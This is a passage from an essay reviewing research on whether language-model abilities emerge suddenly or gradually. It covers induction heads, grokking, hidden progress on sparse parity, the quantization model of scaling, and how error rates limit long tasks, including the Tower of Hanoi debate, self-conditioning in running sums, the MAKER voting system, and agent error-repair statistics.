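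Forecasters can also get more information from the exact score by asking each question many times. Berti and colleagues list a method called PassUntil, which samples answers until one passes, so it can distinguish a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that never does. Other methods predict the loss and use it to predict the score, or test models on easier tasks as proxies for the hard one.

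These methods need some sign of the ability in small models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues tried to produce one by fine-tuning small models on the task. The jump then happened at a smaller size, and with more fine-tuning data it happened at a smaller size still. From the size of this shift they estimated where the jump would come without fine-tuning. On four tests where researchers already knew the answer, including MMLU and GSM8K, they could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation as the small ones would beat chance. That is useful, but Gopher's largest model took about forty times as much computation to train as its second-largest.

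Loss thresholds have a different weakness. A developer can predict when the next model will cross the threshold for a task only after some earlier model has crossed it, so the first crossing still comes as a surprise. If Zhao and colleagues are right about seeds, the best possible forecast for a single expensive training run may be a probability that the model will have the ability, such as 60%, and an estimate of how well it will perform if it does.

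Past guesses about what models need to gain an ability have been wrong. When GPT-3 failed Word in Context, its developers suspected its design and proposed a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. PaLM then beat chance with much the same design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training computation. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that more scale might be enough, and named the 45 BIG-bench tasks that no model could yet do as prime candidates for future emergence. One was a version of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, most of which o3 solved two years later. But o3 used heavy computation on each answer, which a graph of score against model size doesn't show.

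## What changes inside networks as they learn

Test scores can show that a model has improved, but not what changed inside it. To find out, researchers save copies of a network during training and work out what its parts do. They have done this most completely for small networks on simple tasks. The early results from 2022 and 2023 include the best evidence that some changes inside networks are abrupt.

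### Induction heads

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Many of these layers contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that complete repeated patterns. Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model now reaches "Mrs" again. If we treat each word as one token, the pair works like this:

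1. A head in an earlier layer has already added a record of the preceding word, "Mrs", to the model's representation of "Dursley".
2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer searches for a word that carries this record, and finds "Dursley".
3. The later head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The later head is called an induction head. It works even on random sequences of tokens, so it applies a general rule rather than a table of word pairs from the training text. The rule can also mislead. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once it had induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

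Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text, as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th. This difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, and it stayed there. A difference of 0.15 means the model typically gives the correct token about 16% more probability at the 500th token than at the 50th, and 0.4 means about 49% more.

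Induction heads formed in the same period. The loss also briefly fell faster, which left a visible bump in a curve that otherwise gets steadily flatter. Most new abilities affect too few tokens to show up in the average loss, so a visible bump means that predictions changed across much of the text. In the large models, this period fell within the first 1% or 2% of training.

Two experiments on small models are good evidence that the heads caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. A standard model with one layer can't form induction heads, because the second head needs the output of an earlier one. Such models never gained much in-context learning, and their loss curves had no bump. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models did improve, and deeper models improved earlier. In the other experiment, the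 researchers removed heads from trained models. In small models built only from attention heads, nearly all the in-context learning came from the induction heads.

The evidence for large models is weaker because Olsson and colleagues had as few as 15 snapshots of some of them and did no removal experiments on the largest. They also point out that both changes might have a common cause. The model may be learning for the first time to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

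*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirmed the link in a more controlled setting. Small transformers had to label an item using two labelled examples, with five possible labels overall. They first learned part of the task, which was to pick one of the two labels in the examples. Picking between them at random gave about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss suddenly fell almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99%.

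Induction heads are closer to the kind of property a defender of the threshold view needs than anything in the experiments on model size. One-layer models lack them, deeper models gain them quickly, and they help with any text that repeats itself. They also count against Roitblat's claim that language models represent only which tokens occur together, since they work on tokens that never appeared together in training. But they are a poor candidate for the start of intelligence. Every model in the study with at least two layers developed them, including tiny ones built for research. The amount of in-context learning afterwards was also about the same across model sizes, so developing induction heads can't be what separates a strong model from a weak one.

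### Grokking

Induction heads formed early in training. In grokking, by contrast, a network gets its training examples right long before it can handle new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), using a one-layer transformer that learned to add hours on a clock. On an ordinary clock, five hours after nine is two. Their clock had 113 hours, which gives 12,769 possible sums. They trained the network on 30% of these and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

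By examining the weights, they worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, and combines two numbers by adding their angles. To score each possible answer c to the sum a + b, it calculates:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The whole number k sets how many times the wave repeats around the clock. The cosine peaks at 1 when c is the right answer. With only one wave, some wrong answer always scores 0.998, which is too close to 1, so the network adds waves for five values of k, which all peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers removed these waves from the network's output, it did no better than chance. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%.

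Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final method, they could measure how much of it was present in each copy of the network saved during training. They computed a restricted loss, keeping only the five waves, to see how well the network would do with the new method alone. They also computed an excluded loss, removing the five waves, to see how much the network still relied on memory for its training sums.

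| Passes through the data | What happened inside | Performance on new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised its training sums | Poor |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circle method gradually took over the training sums | Still poor |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded | Rose suddenly to nearly perfect |

The change seems to come from weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a network's weights. The circle method uses smaller weights than memorising the answers does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never grokked.

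For about 8,000 passes, this network partly looked up answers and partly worked them out, and the proportions changed smoothly. Arguments about lookup tables usually treat these as two kinds of system. Even if they differ in kind, the network went from one to the other gradually, before the sudden rise in its test score.

The internal measures could not have warned anyone watching the training for the first time, because they depend on the five waves that the researchers found in the finished network. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. When they gave networks more training sums, the long delay disappeared, but performance on old and new sums still improved sharply, at the same time, so limited data explains the delay better than the sharp improvement.

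Later research has extended and complicated these findings. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found internal signs of progress for other operations, but the best measure for addition differed from the best one for multiplication. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking weakened as sums grew from two terms to five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings led networks to qualitatively different methods, so the method Nanda and colleagues found isn't the only possible one. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a two-layer network settles on particular waves by comparing the process to a lottery, in which the waves that happen to start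 in a good position win.

### Progress that no score shows

In the experiments on model size, partial credit often turned a jump into a steady rise. Partial credit can't do this for some tasks, because partial knowledge doesn't improve the answers. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied one such task, called sparse parity. It is like predicting whether a lamp is on by looking at a panel of 50 switches, when the lamp is on only if an odd number of three particular switches are on. A learner sees many examples of the panel and the lamp but isn't told which three switches matter, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A learner that has identified two of the three still can't do better than guess, because the third switch changes the lamp half the time.

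Many kinds of neural network learned this task, and nearly all performed at chance for a long period before their errors fell rapidly. The loss was as flat as the accuracy during that period, so strict scoring can't explain the pattern.

Barak and colleagues found that the networks' weights had been moving in the right direction all along. At the start, the switches that matter affect the training adjustments slightly differently from those that don't, and training amplifies the difference. A measure of how far the weights had moved from their starting values rose steadily while the scores stayed flat. Two other results are evidence against a random search. In a random search, some runs get lucky at the start, but none of a million runs did. The time a network took also depended mostly on its initial weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

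For a simplified network, they worked out why steady amplification looks sudden from outside. With three secret switches, each weight that matters grows at a rate equal to its own square. Suppose such a weight starts at 0.01, in arbitrary units:

| Time | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.02 |
| 90 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 1 |
| 99.9 | 10 |

The same rule applies throughout, including at times 90 and 99. But if the network needs a weight of about 1 to beat chance, it will appear to learn nothing for 99% of the time and then almost everything at once. Barak and colleagues proved a similar result for the simplified network. With a fixed number of secret switches, at least three, it spends nearly all its training time with an error rate of 49% or more, and that share of the time approaches 100% as the panel grows.

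So abilities don't always look gradual under fair marking. A defender of the graded view can still correctly say that the underlying change was gradual in this case. It is less clear how often language models face anything like sparse parity. Someone who knows half the grammar of a language can already predict its text better than someone who knows none, and Barak and colleagues leave open how far real tasks contain hidden problems where partial knowledge doesn't help. Even parity doesn't always produce a flat period, since the error fell steadily from the start in two of the network designs they tried.

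### How small jumps add up to a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that overall loss can fall smoothly even if networks learn some things abruptly, because the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps. The paper proposes that prediction depends on separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. It also proposes that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that larger models learn more of them.

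They also assume that the usefulness of skills follows a power law, as the frequency of words does. If predicting text requires the kth skill with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the loss of a model that has learned the first n skills exceeds its minimum by roughly an amount proportional to 1/n^α. When α is larger, rare skills matter less.

To see how this works, suppose that α is 0.5 and each token depends on exactly one skill. A model has a loss of 1 on tokens whose skill it lacks and 0 on the others. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, each model in this table is ten times the size of the one before:

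| Skills learned | Average loss | Reduction from learning one more skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.236 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.05% |

Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss to about a third, so the loss declines smoothly and predictably. But the same models would improve suddenly or gradually on a test, depending on which skills it requires. On a test that depends only on the 500th skill, the first two models fail every question and the third gets them all right. Scores would improve gradually on a test that draws on fifty skills scattered through the list, and would jump on one whose fifty skills were close together.

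Michaud and colleagues built a task from 500 parity problems, some much more common than others, and trained small networks on it. The networks learned each problem abruptly, roughly in order of how common it was, while the total loss fell smoothly.

Real language models fit the idea less neatly. Michaud and colleagues compared the losses of different-sized models in Pythia, a family of open language models, on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but more typically a token's loss improved at several sizes. They suggest that tokens of the second kind depend on several skills, as a person's height depends on many genes. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve.

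"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" also looked for individual skills in language models. It took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which training would adjust the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense. In one, the model was continuing a numbered sequence, although the numbers differed. The sizes of the groups followed a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, where the theory predicted −1.08. The measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the result is encouraging but not very precise.

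Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest". They concede that it might be simpler to treat all learning as smooth, and that some of the sharp drops could be chance differences between training runs. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that their theory predicts the effect of model size accurately but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps. The paper keeps the discrete skills but changes the assumption about how long each takes to learn. Researchers still use the original theory. For example, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to motivate a formula for training on limited text, where repeating the text can't add rare skills that it doesn't contain.

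Even if the theory is entirely correct, it gives little support to a threshold between statistics and intelligence. On this account, a model learns every skill abruptly, including how to count upwards in a list. A defender of the threshold would have to explain why one skill, or one run of skills, matters more than the thousands of others learned the same way.

### A claim about small language models

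Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a sudden reorganisation in a model that learned to write like Shakespeare one character at a time. The model had 3.6 million parameters and trained on about 1.1 million characters. The researchers trained it five times from different seeds, sampled its writing at intervals over 600 steps, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

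The main change came at around steps 230 to 250 in all five runs. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 characters to 2.5, as words like "you" replaced fragments like "y" and "yo". The number of different misspelled words peaked, then dropped sharply. None of this was visible in the loss, which fell smoothly.

Hong and Hong also split the text into blocks of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each block, and divided the variance of each set of counts by its mean. They would expect a ratio of 1 if correct words turned up independently and at random. The ratio for correct words started near 1 and later fell below it, while the ratio for incorrect words started below 1 and rose towards it. They interpret this swap as a sign of new structure in the model's writing.

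But a falling error rate would produce the same swap without any new structure. If each word has an independent probability p of being correct, the ratio is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. The two ratios are then 0.9 and 0.1 when 10% of words are correct, and 0.1 and 0.9 when 90% are. Any model that goes from mostly wrong words to mostly right ones will show this swap, however slowly it improves.

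Hong and Hong say they avoid harsh scoring because their measures are continuous. But their word counts depend on an all-or-nothing score, because a word counts as correct only if all its letters are right. They also describe their sampling as greedy, meaning it always chooses the most probable character. A small change in probability can therefore change the output abruptly if it moves a character from second place to first.

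The temporary rise in misspellings is harder to dismiss. Hong and Hong compare it to a physical system that has to pass through a less stable state to reach a more stable one. The comparison is interesting, but they studied only the model's output, not its internal workings. They also acknowledge that they tested a single design on a single text, and that commercial models read text in units larger than characters. Their experiment shows that one small model began to spell words fairly quickly. It is much weaker evidence of a phase change than the work on induction heads, where researchers found the mechanism and removed it.

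### Degrees or several thresholds

Beckmann and Queloz propose three tiers of understanding, for concepts, facts and principles. These could be read as three degrees or as three separate thresholds, depending partly on what a model needs to qualify for each.

The first tier requires that some part of a network become active when the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, that it respond to that bridge specifically rather than to any famous landmark, and that its activity affect what the model writes. Researchers at Anthropic tested that effect in Claude 3 Sonnet by forcing the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The second tier adds links between features, such as one from the bridge to San Francisco. Beckmann and Queloz treat grokking as an early sign that training can produce the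 compact procedures of the third tier, and note that a network usually becomes simpler inside when it groks.

The tiers differ in kind, as a list of sums differs from a method of adding. But a network can move between them gradually, as the one that Nanda and colleagues studied did. Features also come in degrees. A network stores more of them than it has neurons, so they overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. A feature may respond strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly to similar bridges, and any exact limit on how weak the second response must be before the model has a concept of that one bridge would be arbitrary. The tiers seem to be different kinds of structure with no sharp boundary between them, much like mammals and the animals they evolved from.

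The tiers also don't apply to a model as a whole. The clock-adding network reaches the highest tier because it has a compact procedure for its one task, but it can do nothing else. A large commercial model might work out one answer from a principle and recite the next from memory. Beckmann and Queloz think this difference affects how far people should trust its answers. If there are thresholds between tiers, a model crosses them separately for each task, and rewording a question may put it back below one.

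A defender of the threshold view could reply that a compact procedure counts only if the system can use it for new purposes, as Krakauer and colleagues require. The clock-adding network clearly fails this test, but induction heads do better. Olsson and colleagues found that some of these heads also complete looser patterns, in which an earlier example only resembles the current one, and they suggest that this may account for most in-context learning in large models. If so, one compact mechanism serves many kinds of text. Krakauer and colleagues could still object that matching a new case to an earlier one is only part of what they mean by intelligence, because the model applies the same procedure each time and doesn't modify it to suit a new problem.

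## Controlled tests of long tasks

Long multiplication consists of easy steps. To work out 7 × 49, one multiplies 7 by 9, writes down the 3, carries the 6, multiplies 7 by 4 and adds the 6, which gives 343. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew such procedures as graphs in which each point is a partial result and each arrow runs from one result to another that depends on it. A wrong carry can make all the results that depend on it wrong. Researchers have since looked for similar tasks, with easy steps and a length they can control, to find out why language models fail when a task gets longer.

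### The Tower of Hanoi

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple ran the test that drew the most attention. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with disks stacked by size on one of three pegs, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the task while the rules stay the same. The researchers ran 25 attempts at each size and checked every move with a simulator, counting an attempt as failed if any move was wrong.

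Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, the model also wrote less reasoning, although it was usually well below its output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

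We should expect a steep drop even if nothing about the model's reasoning changes. Doubling the number of moves squares the chance of a perfect solution. Suppose a model solves five disks 95% of the time and its step error rate stays the same in larger puzzles:

| Disks | Moves | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% |
| 9 | 511 | 43% |
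| 10 | 1,023 | 18% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 3% |

But the models failed sooner than this. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. At the error rate used for the table, half of all attempts would get past move 400. So the models must have made more errors per move in the larger puzzles, and a small, constant error rate can't fully explain the failures.

### What the critics found

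*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, attributes the failures to the design of the test. One objection is that the answers were too long for the models' output limits. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks. As he acknowledges, the limit can't explain failures at eight disks. He suggests that models stop early by choice, and quotes one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some unfinished lists of moves, but not a wrong move near the start of one.

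Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for a reliable figure. This suggests the models knew the method, but the solution is a standard programming exercise, so they may have remembered it. Shojaee and colleagues respond that letting models use such tools wouldn't test their reasoning, and they cite the Chinese room to show that a system can use tools well without understanding. By that argument, though, a model that listed all 255 moves correctly wouldn't have shown understanding either.

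Lawsen's best point is that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, have no solution, but the researchers had counted the models' answers to them as failures. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless his own agent is there too. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. The researchers later dropped these cases, but they point out that most models were already failing at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and that the first mistake could come as early as move 4.

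Accumulated slips are a poor explanation for that. A model that can make 31 correct moves in one puzzle but goes wrong by the fourth move in another probably lacks something the second puzzle requires. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few River Crossing puzzles of this size in training because they are rare on the web.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, a task that can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. So a solution's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

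Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked the model for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still struggled at around eight disks, and they attribute this partly to limits on its cognition. But it still had to get all 255 moves right, so accumulated slips would produce the same result. When two copies of the model took turns, they had trouble with as few as four disks, and often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. Accumulated slips are a harder way to explain that failure.

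*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. Every puzzle had ten disks, and the researchers varied only how many of the opening moves they asked for. They also numbered the disks in a random order so a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the curve that the paper's model predicts if small random errors accumulate. This is better evidence for accumulation than the original test could give, although a good fit doesn't exclude other causes.

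Shojaee and colleagues have evidence that seems to support the opposite view. Models normally choose each token partly at random. With that randomness switched off, DeepSeek-R1 failed every eight-disk puzzle, but with it on, the model solved 18% of them and didn't fail completely until nine disks. They infer that random sampling isn't the main cause of the collapse. That seems right, but a model can make mistakes without it. Switching it off mainly makes the model give the same answer each time, so a single wrong move in that answer makes every attempt fail.

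### A test that needs no plan

When a model fails in the puzzle experiments, it is hard to tell whether it lost track of the plan or made a mistake in following it. Sinha and colleagues removed the need for a plan. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct replies to "apple" and then "chair" are 12 and −18.

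The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking, although the task required no extra knowledge and its steps did not get harder.

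To fall below 50% within 15 turns, a model has to make errors on about 4.5% of steps on average, but its accuracy on the first step was nearly perfect. So the error rate per step was rising. Errors carried over from earlier totals can't alone explain this, because when Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy turn by turn, they counted a reply as correct if the model had added the new number properly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong.

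Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the model's falling accuracy: the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the earlier replies contained no errors, so length alone causes some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

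Larger models did better on long tasks. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no mistakes, but even they did worse when it was full of them.

Other researchers have found that length by itself harms performance. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites experiments in which models did worse on the same task when the extra text was only blank space.

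Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency as in-context learning. Induction heads, for example, help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. This is useful when the pattern is a series of correct sums, but after a series of wrong ones, another wrong sum is a likely continuation. Critics who call language models next-token predictors have a point here, because the training objective seems to have made the models behave in a way that people usually don't. People tend to get better at a repetitive task with practice.

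But the effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 was about the same however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. The training may have taught the models to aim for a correct answer rather than a likely continuation. Or they may have worked on each turn afresh, since their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Because the same Qwen3 network has this weakness only when reasoning is off, self-conditioning is a poor candidate for a line between two kinds of system.

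Simpler remedies worked less well. When the researchers told models to check the previous total before adding the next number, the Gemma models improved at first but filled their context sooner and then did worse. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only because the latest total is all the model needs.

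Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside their own test, in a published collection of failed agent runs. They judged that something like it was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of questions for general assistants), 33% on a simulated online shop and 48% on a simulated household. These figures are rough because, as they say, deciding which steps count as errors in these tasks is a matter of judgement.

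### How long a list a model can add

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add no more than about six words. Reasoning models did far better. The last column of the table is calculated from the horizon formula, assuming each word carries the same independent risk of error.

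| Model (2025) | Longest list | Implied step error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 words | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words | 1 in 540 |

GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro could, but its implied accuracy per word was less than 0.2 percentage points higher (99.99% versus 99.81%). These figures don't require GPT-5 to be a different kind of system from the others.

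A model can add a list of numbers in any order, so it could in principle shorten the task by adding many at once. Sinha and colleagues therefore tried a version in which the model multiplies a series of small matrices, for which no such shortcut is known. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without reasoning but managed considerably more with it, so the benefit of reasoning doesn't depend on the shortcut.

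*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) offers more recent evidence that errors need not ruin a long chain of steps. A model made 196 calls to software tools to work through MD5, a standard procedure for turning a file into a short fingerprint. Each call depended on the results of earlier ones, and a single wrong bit would make the fingerprint wrong. To have even a 50% chance of finishing without correcting any errors, a model has to make fewer than about 1 error in 280 calls.

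### A million moves

With 20 disks, the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, got every move right using GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that doesn't reason before answering. Their system, called MAKER, works like this:

1. For each move, it starts a new call to the model and supplies the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
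2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format.
4. It collects further replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the new position to the next call.

Suppose a reply is correct with probability p, and that all the wrong replies agree with one another, which is the worst case. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the chance that the right one wins is:

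1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

Short replies were wrong roughly once in a thousand times. At exactly that rate, the formula gives:

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | almost 0 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 1 million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% |

Like von Neumann's scheme, voting fails if the same mistake keeps recurring. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. In the full puzzle, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious replies also helped. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were right only around 90% of the time, and when the researchers repaired badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, more moves started with two wrong votes.

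The step error rate stayed about the same however many disks there were. One of the models they tested was o3-mini, whose accuracy had collapsed on the larger puzzles in the Apple study. This suggests that individual moves aren't much harder in a large puzzle than in a small one, and that models fail because they have to produce a long series of moves in one answer. But the comparison isn't exact, because MAKER's strategy gives the next move from the current position and the previous move, whereas the recursive procedure that Shojaee and colleagues supplied also requires a model to remember how far it has got.

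### The model or the system

MAKER's reliability comes only partly from its model, GPT-4.1 mini, which has a high chance of getting each move right. The rest comes from software that keeps track of the disks, counts votes and rejects bad replies, and from the people who divided up the task. Similarly, double-entry bookkeeping can make a bank's accounts more accurate than any of its clerks without making the clerks more intelligent.

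MAKER therefore shows that task success can cross a threshold without any change in the model. The same model goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success when the required lead rises from one vote to three. If a new product suddenly completes much longer tasks, we can't tell from its success alone whether the model or the software around it has improved.

Writing down a counter can help a model keep its place in a long task, much as people keep a tally on paper when they have a lot to count. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* reports that the model in the MD5 experiment sometimes lost track of which round it was on, but that in a different task, a counter didn't slip when the model wrote it out explicitly. Because the tasks were different, this isn't a direct comparison.

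Software also affects how well the most recent models perform. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for three-dimensional scenes in which a chain of events unfolds correctly. In one of its tests, the performance of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 dropped sharply at around five steps, but declined more gradually when the model worked through Claude Code, a program that lets it edit files and run commands. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only about a fifth as much on 13-step chains as on short ones, but its score fell less when it used a similar program, Codex CLI. The scenes also become more complicated as steps are added, so we can't tell from these results how much of the decline comes from length.

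In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) survey 1,547 papers on long tasks. They say that one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems is how to separate the model's contribution from the software's, though they report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks with better software around it.

### When nobody supplies the plan

All these tests make some part of the work easier than it normally is. Sinha and colleagues supply the plan and the knowledge, and they say that doing well on their test is necessary but not sufficient for doing real long tasks. Their main measure counts a run as over at the first wrong total, even if the model later corrects it. Real work often allows corrections, but it also offers many possible actions at each step and sometimes several good plans.

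They argue that the models in the Apple study failed at execution, because a model that follows the right plan for many moves must know it. This is plausible for the Tower of Hanoi but less convincing for River Crossing, where the models went wrong within a few moves. The running-sum test shows that models can fail at long tasks even when their planning isn't at fault, but it can't show that their planning is sound. Krakauer and colleagues could accept all of these results and still ask whether the models can find a plan, since a calculator also follows instructions reliably.

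MAKER has the same limitation. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which produces ideas and strategies, from execution, and say that their experiment tested only execution. Voting is also much easier when each step has one right answer that a computer can match exactly. Two good opening paragraphs for a report will almost never be identical, so a system would need another way to decide whether they count as the same answer.

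Cutting a task into very small pieces can also make errors harder to correct. *LEAD* (2026) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, again with the strategy supplied. It found that dividing the task kept the models stable, but they needed some of the neighbouring steps to correct errors. A call given only the current position can't detect an earlier call's mistake.

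Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let models divide up the work themselves. In a preliminary version, some calls to the model propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and others solve the smallest pieces. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, but people worked out the steps for that task long ago. A problem that nobody yet knows how to divide would be a more informative test.

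## How often working agents err and recover

An agent looking for a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake at the next step and, three steps later, reopened the airline's website to continue the search. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs in which agents used websites, edited documents and spreadsheets, or worked across several programs. The agents repaired 725 of these errors, about half, without help. Nobody had planted the errors or given the agents a plan, so the runs are closer to ordinary work than the controlled tests, which used running sums and disk puzzles.

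### Fewer errors and more repairs

If language models improve by making fewer errors and repairing more of them, newer models should do better on both counts. Duan and colleagues' ReInBench dataset allows a rough check. Agents using three different models attempted the same tasks from OSWorld, a test in which an agent operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. The last two columns show the totals divided by the number of runs.

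| Model | Runs | Errors | Repaired | Errors per run | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 268 (46%) | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 226 (66%) | 1.01 | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 165 (61%) | 0.79 | 0.31 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newer of the two Claude models, made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and repaired a larger share of them. Unrepaired errors fell from 1.05 per run to 0.35. Fewer errors alone would have reduced them to 0.55, and better repair alone to 0.66. Differences in which tasks went wrong don't fully explain the gap in repair, because on tasks where all three agents made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 44% of its errors and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64%.

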